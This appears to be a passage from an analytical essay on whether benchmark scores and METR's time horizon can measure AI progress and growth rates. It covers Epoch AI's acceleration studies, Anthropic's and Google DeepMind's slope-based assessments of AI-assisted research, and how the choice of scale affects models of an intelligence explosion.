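The same exponential growth in the time horizon produces linear gains for the first company and exponential gains for the second. To defend the time horizon as a measure of economic usefulness, we would need to know which company most employers resemble, and we can't learn that from METR's tasks.

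The early evidence on productivity doesn't show usefulness rising at the same rate as the horizon. While the horizon grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers first found that AI slowed them by roughly 20%, then that it sped them up by a similar amount, though the later finding came with many caveats.

### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. If minutes were literally amounts of capability, then, strangely, an update released two and a half months later would be a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

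Measurement error is one possible explanation. At the lower end of its confidence interval, Opus 4.6 would be only 25 minutes ahead of the central estimate for Opus 4.5, but at the upper end it would be 61 hours ahead, which would make the problem far worse. The 80% horizon rose by only about 40%, so by that measure the update added less than half as much as everything before it.

Neither reply works for long, because each doubling of an exponentially growing quantity adds as much as all the growth before it. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of about 137 minutes. The gain, about 33 times GPT-4's horizon, is far too large to attribute to noise.

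This is reasonable as a statement about task length alone. A savings account that keeps doubling also gains more in its last doubling than in all the earlier ones combined. It is hard to believe only as a statement about capability, because it makes all the progress from the earliest computers to GPT-4 a small fraction of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

A defender could say that we should compare ratios instead of differences. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is then a factor of 2.5, much smaller than the factor of 34 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These sizes are more believable, but treating equal ratios as equal advances is the same as taking logarithms, which turns a horizon with a constant doubling time into a straight line. It is therefore hard for the defender to have both exponential growth in capability and believable sizes for each advance.

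### Who timed the tasks

If the people timed on METR's tasks had all been half as fast, every time horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%, because the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

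ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks. If those people were twice as fast as the ones who timed the easy tasks, the long tasks would appear half as long as they should, and METR would have missed one doubling over the period. This error would affect the growth rate because it changes with difficulty, whereas a constant error would cancel out.

METR thinks its task times are probably longer than experts who already know the project would need. It compares its contractors to a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

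### Other fields and other success rates

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that a model's horizon is 16 hours in programming and 15 minutes in another field, and both double every four months. The programming horizon is 64 times as long, which is six doublings, so the other field is two years behind. The model couldn't yet be relied on for 16-hour tasks in that field, even though both horizons are growing at the same rate.

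In some fields the time horizon hardly works as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of paid work. When the relationship is weak, the slope of the curve, $\alpha$, is close to zero, and small improvements in the success rate produce large changes in the horizon. A rise from 50% to 52% on tasks of a given length lengthens the horizon by 8% if $\alpha$ is 1, but more than doubles it if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

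The horizon also depends on the required success rate. In the worked example, it was one hour at 50%, 15 minutes at 80% and 36 seconds at 99%. As long as every model's curve has the same slope, the three horizons stay in proportion and share a doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian find that a shared slope predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do, and METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%. The horizon lengths are less certain than the trends. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but couldn't rule out any increase from zero to 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

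The largest gap may be between test tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Its researchers found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks in the November update.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Naam's METR figures were converted from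 scores on Epoch's index, so conversion errors may account for part of the gap.

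## Growth rates before and after a change in the kind of system

A doubling time sums up a trend in one figure, so it is informative only if the data follow a single trend. In late 2024, AI companies moved from language models that answer straight away to reasoning models. The lines on Epoch AI's and METR's graphs both became steeper at about that time. This may be because AI started to improve faster, because it made a one-time jump, or because the tests started to overstate its gains.

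### Jumps, bends and changes of instrument

After a jump, a trend continues at its old rate from a higher level. After a change in slope, it starts from the old level and climbs at a new rate. Both can happen at once, in which case the score after the break is

$$y(t) = a + bt + J + c\,(t - t_0).$$

Here $a + bt$ is the old trend, $t_0$ is the date of the break, $J$ is the size of the jump and $c$ is the extra slope. Forecasters care mostly about $c$ because, unlike the one-time jump, the extra slope adds to the score every year.

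Distinguishing a jump from a change in slope takes a long record. Suppose a new kind of model scores 4 points above the old trend three months after the break, and its successor scores 6 points above it after nine months. The excess has grown by 2 points in half a year, so the slope has risen by 4 points a year and the jump was 3 points. But each score could be off by one point. If the true excesses were 5 and 5, there was a jump of 5 points and no change in slope. If they were 3 and 7, the slope rose by 8 points a year and the jump was only 1 point. Real errors are larger. Epoch AI gives a range of 139.9 to 143.8 for the score of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

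A change of measuring instrument can produce either pattern even if AI keeps improving at the same rate. For example, if a thermometer's marks above 30 degrees are printed too close together, its reading will climb faster above 30 even though the room is warming steadily. No number of readings from that thermometer alone would reveal the fault; finding it would require a second thermometer without the same fault.

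### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden technological advances, measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it contains. The group projects the earlier trend forward to the date of the jump, then divides the excess over that projection by the yearly rate of improvement. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram.

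Unlike a plain time lag, the figure depends on the scale used, though it is easy to grasp and seems to make jumps in different technologies comparable. The table below applies a simple version of the method to three scores from Epoch AI's index. The last column replaces each score with a number that doubles every 5 points, roughly as METR's time horizon did when Epoch launched the index.

| Model | Release | Index score | Rescaled, with GPT-4 at 1 |
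|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 134.1 | 3.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.8 |
| **Years of earlier progress by which o1 beat a straight-line trend** | | **1.4** | **4.8** |

Both columns have the same models in the same order with the same release dates, but the jump is more than three times as large in the last column. AI Impacts tries to limit this freedom by using a straight line or an exponential curve, whichever fits the earlier record better. That helps when the record is long, but here there are only two earlier points, and both curves fit them exactly.

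A lag avoids the problem because it runs between two dates on which a model actually reached the level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from another company to match o1's score. Epoch AI dates it to April 9, 2025, 113 days after o1, and this lag is the same in either column. AI Impacts' figure is an estimate of when the old methods would have reached the level if nothing new had come along. Making that estimate means extending the old trend beyond the data, and the result depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

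### The acceleration of 2024

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The rate rose by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch noted that both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and the leading companies' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

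April 2024 is a little early for that explanation, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. A jump could account for the difference. A fitted line that can bend but can't have a gap can only accommodate a jump of $J$ points by bending $J/c$ years too soon, where $c$ is the extra slope after the bend, in points per year. With $c = 7$, a jump of 3 points would make the apparent bend about five months earlier, moving it from September to April.

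But the scores also suggest that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's best score rose less than 2 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Six months later, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored almost 7 points higher than that version of GPT-4 Turbo. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The slope before the break is therefore poorly known, which makes any claim that progress became 90% faster uncertain too.

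In April 2026 Epoch AI returned to the question with a more careful study. It used four measures of capability:

- its own index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several tests, ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath
- an index built from the individual results on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

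To each of these the researchers fitted eight curves, listed here from the slowest growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | Changes once, if at all |
| Line with a logarithm | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Speeds up very gradually |
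| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Speeds up, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Reaches infinity at the date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve can always be made to fit old data, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with the later scores, then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the test. The first test used data up to June 2024 for Epoch's index and up to January 2024 for METR's horizon. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

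They also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of which models to include can create a trend. If a company splits one large update into five small ones, a graph with one point per release may appear to show a burst of progress. In one of the four methods, they therefore drew straight lines between record-setting models and took a value for every day, so that more frequent releases made no difference. The main conclusions held for all four methods.

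On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. METR's graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a slope two to three times as steep means a doubling time a half to a third as long. Growth in task length could therefore be exponential both before and after the break, but faster than exponential over the whole period.

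The study gives good evidence that the three measures did not follow one straight line, but much weaker evidence that they followed two. Several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI accepts that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The two-line model also used information that the others lacked, namely which AI models were reasoning models. The researchers drew that distinction after the reasoning models had done well, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn it. The distinction is also not perfectly clean, because within a few months companies began to use more reinforcement learning, to let models write out their reasoning, and to spend more computing power on each answer. The data can't show how much each change contributed.

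WeirdML was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

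### Whether the tests changed with the models

Critics of both graphs instead attribute the bend in the line to a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, most of them in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems. Reasoning models are strongest in these subjects, so the new mix of tests may have exaggerated their general progress.

Benchmarks released since 2024 also have higher discrimination than older ones, by a factor that the critics calculate as about 1.5, or about 2 if they remove a term that limits extreme values. Epoch's method corrects for this fully only if it estimates the discrimination correctly. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, gains on new benchmarks count for a third more than they should. Suppose all the progress before the break came from old benchmarks and all the progress after it came from new ones. Correcting the error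 would then cut the 90% acceleration to a little over 40%. The error would therefore explain about half of the bend, and the rest would have to come from the change of subject or from AI.

METR's graph may still have this problem even though every model is given the same tasks, because the suite combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest quarter comes mainly from SWAA, which consists of small steps in software work, and most of the rest comes from HCAST, whose tasks require many steps. The leading models' progress sped up at about the time they mastered the shortest quarter.

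A small improvement on each step produces a larger improvement on a task with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task only 35% of the time. If it improves to 95% on each step, it will complete the task 60% of the time. The odds of success on a single step have roughly doubled, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, while the odds on the whole task have multiplied by 2.8. Since METR's formula uses the logarithm of the odds, with the same slope for short and long tasks, the same improvement counts for about 1.4 times as much on ten-step tasks. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve about 40% faster when the test changed from single-step to ten-step tasks.

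These numbers are only an illustration, but they match the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI first found on METR's graph. They are well below the two- to threefold difference that the later study found between reasoning models and other models.

If the critics are right, the agreement between the two graphs is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have the same fault. The mathematics index combines one easier test from before 2024 with harder, more discriminating tests from later. WeirdML uses one set of problems throughout and shows no bend, as the critics would expect. Epoch AI would expect the same result if reasoning training had improved only the skills it was aimed at, so WeirdML can't settle the matter.

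Both sides accept that models became much better at competition mathematics after 2024. They disagree about whether to call that an acceleration of AI capability as a whole, and about how large the acceleration was. Epoch AI itself warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up.

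### Evidence that could decide between them

The two explanations lead to different predictions about developers who are behind the leaders. If the join in METR's suite caused the bend, every developer's line should have steepened when its models mastered about a quarter of the tasks, whether that happened in 2024 or a year later. If reasoning training caused it, each line should have steepened when that developer adopted reasoning training, whatever level its models had reached. Makers of open-weight models, who usually trail by some months, would be a useful comparison.

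Researchers could also compare all the models on the same tasks. They could estimate METR's trend from the HCAST tasks alone and check whether it still bends. For the index, they could choose benchmarks from before 2024 that span a wide range of difficulty and run every model on all of them, but the best models now get nearly everything right on most old benchmarks.

Some models come in two versions, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Testing both on the same questions on the same day would measure the jump without estimating a trend, but it would not measure the change in slope. For that, researchers would have to follow both versions through several generations, and even then the version with reasoning switched off might have benefited from the new training.

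Progress on work that only people can judge, such as planning research or editing a long report, is the hardest evidence to collect and probably the most important. If AI as a whole sped up, progress on this work should have sped up too. If the acceleration came from training on checkable answers, progress here should have continued at about its old pace. A record of this progress would need judges who apply the same standard for years, and almost nobody was keeping one in 2023.

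### The slope ratio at Anthropic

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used the change in its models' rate of improvement to help decide how dangerous they are. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it considers whether AI is compressing two years of progress into one. To measure this, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores of its best models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Dividing the slopes is legitimate because the AECI is an interval scale.

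For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models the company chose as the break. To see why this choice matters so much, suppose a company releases six models at equal intervals, and they score 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 114. We can place the break at the third, fourth or fifth model and fit one line up to that model and another from it onwards.

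| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Fourth model | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fifth model | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

All three ratios are due to the last model's unusually high score. The later the break, the fewer ordinary models there are to offset that score. If the last model had scored 112, the ratios would have been between 1.3 and 2.

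The ratio also depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview's own score, which had a wide margin of error because Anthropic had too few hard tests. The company checked that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it left out families of benchmarks or groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. These checks would catch a fluke, but they don't make up for the shortage of hard tests. They also can't show whether the model is a one-time jump or the start of a new growth rate, because that depends on later models. Anthropic did not predict which it would be.

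The range includes 2, so whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed depends on the choice of breakpoint. The company did not have to choose one, because it concluded that AI had not caused the bend. In interviews, the people who had made the main advances said that the models available at the time had given them little help. Employees surveyed estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of overall progress, because research also requires computing power. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed.

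The interviews provide the strongest of these arguments, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic considers the details of the advances too sensitive to publish. The company also pointed out that the slope up to Claude Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. Any effect of the new model on research would show up in its successors.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

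Six months later, in October 2026, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon described the opposite pattern. The company's General Capability Index had been rising steadily by about 0.1 points a month, and Argon scored above that trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and greater organisational investment. It concluded that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

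A rate of 0.1 points a month can't be compared with Epoch's 14 points a year, because the two scales have unrelated units. On the Intelligence Index, an outside test, Argon scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the last Google model outside the Flash class, which had come out more than seven months earlier. The 23-point gain can't be compared with 0.1 points a month without a past trend on each index. If Google had also published Argon's distance from its own line, dividing that distance by 0.1 would give the number of months the model was early. A score 0.3 points above the line, for example, would be three months ahead.

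Part of Argon's gain may also come from writing more. It produced an average of 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000. A company can often raise a reasoning model's score by letting it write more before it answers. A trend in the best score therefore reflects both better models and longer outputs, and longer outputs contributed much less before 2024.

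On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) traces the remarks to a *Financial Times* interview and adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

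The two statements are partly compatible. Suppose that progress gets harder every year, and that Google's researchers would by now have slowed to 0.07 points a month on their own. If AI contributes the other 0.03, it is a major factor in the company's progress, yet the trend is still a straight line. The growth rate alone is therefore not enough to identify its causes. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about the speed of releases, and releasing four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks may reflect a change in scheduling more than in capability. The statements still differ on why recent models did so well. The October report attributed Argon's lead over the trend to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for the series as a whole. Three of the four models in the series came out after Argon, so their scores on the internal index would help to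 show whether Argon was the start of a steeper line.

### When old and new systems share no test

Claude Mythos Preview was already near the top of the available tests. If models keep improving faster than people can write harder tests, or if a new kind of system takes over as reasoning models did, old and new systems may eventually have no useful test in common. The old systems would score zero on any test that wasn't trivial for the new ones.

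The equations behind Epoch's index show what would be lost. A model's expected score depends on $\alpha(C - D)$, the benchmark's discrimination multiplied by the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose that the new models and their tests form a separate group, with no middling scores to link them to the old group. For every model and test in the new group, we can make the replacements

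$$C \to uC + v, \qquad D \to uD + v, \qquad \alpha \to \frac{\alpha}{u},$$

for any $v$ and any positive $u$. None of the predicted scores changes. The value of $v$ sets the size of the jump between the groups, and $u$ sets the slope of progress within the new one. If the old models improved by 10 points a year and the new ones appear to improve by 20, choosing $u = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the two rates equal. The slope ratio that Anthropic relies on would then have no meaning, even though progress within each group could still be steady and easy to measure.

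METR's measure would fail differently, because it relies on how long tasks take people, and a task that nobody can complete has no such time. METR could ask experts to estimate the time, as it already does for many of its longest tasks, but for work that no person has ever done, they would be guessing how long a hypothetical person would take. The time horizon could then double every four months only because the guesses did.

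Progress can still be measured after machines surpass people. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, and their ratings are still informative because each new version plays against the one before. Estimating the gap between two versions requires losses as well as wins. If a new program wins all 100 games against its predecessor, the rating gap could be anything above about 600 points, and further wins would only raise that minimum. Testers can add programs of intermediate strength between them. AI companies could similarly keep retired models and partly trained versions of new ones usable, so that every test has some models that get only part of it right.

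Testers could also restore a contest by cutting the new system's computing power until it did no better than the old one on the same tasks. If each generation could match its predecessor with a tenth of the computing power, the saving would have a true zero and a real growth rate. But that rate would measure only efficiency at work the old systems could already do. Testers could not calculate a saving for a problem that no earlier system could solve with any amount of computing power.

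## What grows in models of self-improving AI

Theories of an intelligence explosion describe machines far beyond any current test, so benchmarks can't supply a scale for them. I. J. Good didn't need a scale in 1965, because he argued only that better machines would design better machines. Later writers added percentages and equations, which require a measure that does more than rank machines.

Thorstad points out that Good's claim makes most sense if general intelligence is an unambiguous concept that applies to machines as well as people. He grants this for the sake of argument, because many AI researchers talk this way and he would rather dispute the growth rates. But such a concept would at most let us rank people and machines together. A percentage growth rate also requires a scale with a true zero, as does the usual claim that the resulting machine would be "orders of magnitude" more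 intelligent than a person.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turns Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He concludes that machines more intelligent than any person would soon lead to superintelligent ones, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The crucial premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

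The comparison with a mouse requires at least an interval scale, and "proportionate" requires a ratio scale. Suppose the first designer scores 100 and each machine scores 10% more than its designer. We can also record the natural logarithm of every score.

| Generation | Score | Gain | Logarithm of score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 4.605 | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 4.700 | 2.07% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 4.796 | 2.03% |
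| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 4.891 | 1.99% |

The same machines satisfy the thesis when measured by their scores but not when measured by the logarithms of those scores. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence.

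We know intuitively that people are more intelligent than mice, but not how many times more. The choice of scale greatly affects how many generations machines need to reach superintelligence, which Chalmers suggests might mean 100 times human intelligence. If the designer who scores 100 is human, the machines pass 100 times that score after 49 generations, but they need almost 4,800 to reach 100 times the human value on the logarithmic scale.

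Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It replaces intelligence with a "self-amplifying" capacity, $G$, and another capacity we care about, $H$. Programming ability could be $G$, for example, and some kind of scientific reasoning could be $H$. This avoids having to combine unlike abilities into one score, but it doesn't avoid the problem of scale. Chalmers accepts any positive numbers as a measure of a capacity if they rank systems correctly, which is only an ordinal condition. He then defines self-amplification with ratios. If $G'(x)$ is the highest value of $G$ that system $x$ could give to a machine it creates, then whenever system $a$ has more $G$ than system $b$,

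$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

A 10% gain per generation meets this condition for the scores in the table but not for their logarithms. Whether programming ability amplifies itself therefore depends on which of many equally correct sets of numbers we choose. The condition linking $G$ to $H$ is less demanding because it requires only that a large enough increase in $G$ can raise $H$ above any level, which remains true if we take the logarithm of either.

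Chalmers uses the computing pioneer Alan Turing as evidence for proportionality. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The example also equates design ability with intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad also doubts that the difference in design ability was small. Nobody has a scale that covers Turing, other people and early computers, which we would need to call that difference small and the difference between the resulting machines large.

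### Recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom breaks the process down into two quantities:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. These units must be the same size at every level of intelligence, so the equation requires at least an interval scale. Once the machine does its own design work, in proportion to its intelligence, the scale also needs a true zero.

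If $I$ is the machine's intelligence, $cI$ its design effort and $R$ the recalcitrance, the equation becomes $dI/dt = cI/R$. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers two cases. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, the rate of change is proportional to $I^2$, and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

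However, recalcitrance can be constant on one scale and rising on another. Suppose each extra point of intelligence takes one unit of effort. Going from 1 to 2 then takes one unit, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four, so recalcitrance is constant per point but rises with each doubling. When recalcitrance per point falls as $1/I$, every doubling takes the same effort, so recalcitrance per doubling is constant. We therefore have to decide which steps count as equal progress before we can say whether AI research is getting harder.

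Some of Bostrom's claims avoid this difficulty. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists three speeds at which AI might go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are based on dates, so applying them requires only agreement on what counts as reaching each level.

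### Exponential growth in a differential equation

Recent models of self-improvement often use an equation from economics,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where $A$ is the AI's capability, $k$ is a positive constant and $r$ determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When $r = 1$, capability grows exponentially. When $r$ is greater than 1, growth is singular, meaning that the model carries capability to infinity at a finite date.

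Ord asks what happens if we measure the same machines by $B = \log A$. The rules of calculus give

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{1}{A}\,\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r-1}.$$

For $r = 1$, the right-hand side is just $k$, so $B$ rises in a straight line.

| Value of $r$ | Growth of $A$ | Growth of $B = \log A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Slows down |
| ½ | Quadratic | Slows down |
| 1 | Exponential | Linear |
| 2 | Singular | Singular |

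Whether growth counts as exponential therefore depends on the measure, and so does the value of $r$. For example, squaring every capability score changes an $r$ of 2 to 1.5. But growth that is singular in $A$ is also singular in $B$, which leads to Ord's main result about measurement.

### Why singular growth survives rescaling

For any rule $dA/dt = f(A)$ under which capability keeps rising, a small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. We can add up these times to find how long the machine takes to rise from its starting level, $A_0$, past every finite level:

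$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

Growth is singular if the total is finite. Otherwise, the machine may improve extremely quickly but never reaches infinity. The table shows three rules, each with a constant chosen so that a rise from 2 to 4 takes a year.

| Growth rate proportional to | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | From 16 to 32 | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
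| $A$ | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Forever |
| $A \log A$ | 12 months | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.9 months | Forever |
| $A^2$ | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 24 months |

Under the middle rule, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is super-exponential. But the doubling times still add up without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Although Kurzweil writes about a "singularity", he found this rule more plausible than one that leads to infinity, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

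Replacing $A$ with its logarithm doesn't change the date on which the machine passes each level. If $g(B)$ is the growth rate on the new scale, then

$$\frac{dB}{g(B)} = \frac{dA}{f(A)},$$

so the sum contains exactly the same waiting times. Because $\log A$ grows without limit whenever $A$ does, both reach infinity on the same date. Ord calls two measures similar if whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. Growth that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar measure. By Thorstad's account of one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Measured in doublings, it rises by 1 and then by about 10 in all, but it still becomes infinite at 18 months.

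Whether growth is exponential or super-exponential, however, depends on the measure used. Under the $A\log A$ rule, $A$ grows super-exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of its logarithm grows linearly. None of the three reaches infinity at a finite date, so growth is non-singular on all three measures.

As Ord points out, nobody in the field seems to expect a real machine to become infinitely capable. Singular growth can still be a good model for a while, as exponential growth can be for bacteria that will eventually run out of food. Thorstad recalls a warning from demography. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. The model failed because growth slowed. The scale was not at fault, since population is a count of people.

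Ord's result is also hard to use in practice. The integral runs over every level up to infinity, so no finite record can establish whether it converges. Two rules for growth could agree at every level AI has reached so far and differ at higher levels. Ord considers measurements of increasing returns to be limited evidence for singular growth. An exponential growth rate, by contrast, is easy to estimate from a few years of data, but a different choice of scale can change the rate or make the growth no longer exponential.

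### Generation time

Ord also accounts for the steps in which AI improves. Researchers, human or artificial, must design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. Growth can be singular only if generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and if capability rises without limit over those generations.

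Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a process in 1985. Suppose artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. But if each generation takes at least a week, at most about 520 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains are.

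Generation time is measured in weeks or months, so we can track it without measuring intelligence, although some kinds of improvement have no clear generations. Doubling time is a poor substitute. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and so on. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, and continues towards zero. This looks like an approach to infinity, but there are still only two generations a year. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

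### When infinity means 100%

Two measures are not similar in Ord's sense if one can go to infinity while the other has a limit. In his example, the mean time between failures can grow without bound, while the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

| Year | Success rate | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 3.5 | 99.5% | 200 |
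| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The number of tasks per failure grows faster and faster and reaches infinity in year 4, while the success rate rises in a straight line to 100%, which is remarkable but not paradoxical. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from how they describe a system. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates would remove it, though the infinity at the centre remained.

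Ord thinks that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures, and METR's formula supports the comparison. If the odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long, raising the horizon from 8 hours to 80 raises the chance of completing an eight-hour task from 50% to 91%. A horizon of 800 hours raises it to 99%, and an infinite horizon to 100%. One of the curves that Epoch AI tried on the logarithm of the time horizon goes to infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the horizon itself would also become infinite on that date, but the success rate would only rise to 100%.

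A model with an infinite time horizon would complete tasks like METR's without fail, whatever their length. According to Ord, it might still be less intelligent than a person, because it could lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from a few examples. Another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that such reliability would shorten generation times much, since a time horizon measures how long tasks are, not how fast a model works.

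### Efficiency in place of intelligence

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by modelling something easier to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Its simplest model tracks computational efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to run an AI researcher of a given ability. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers.

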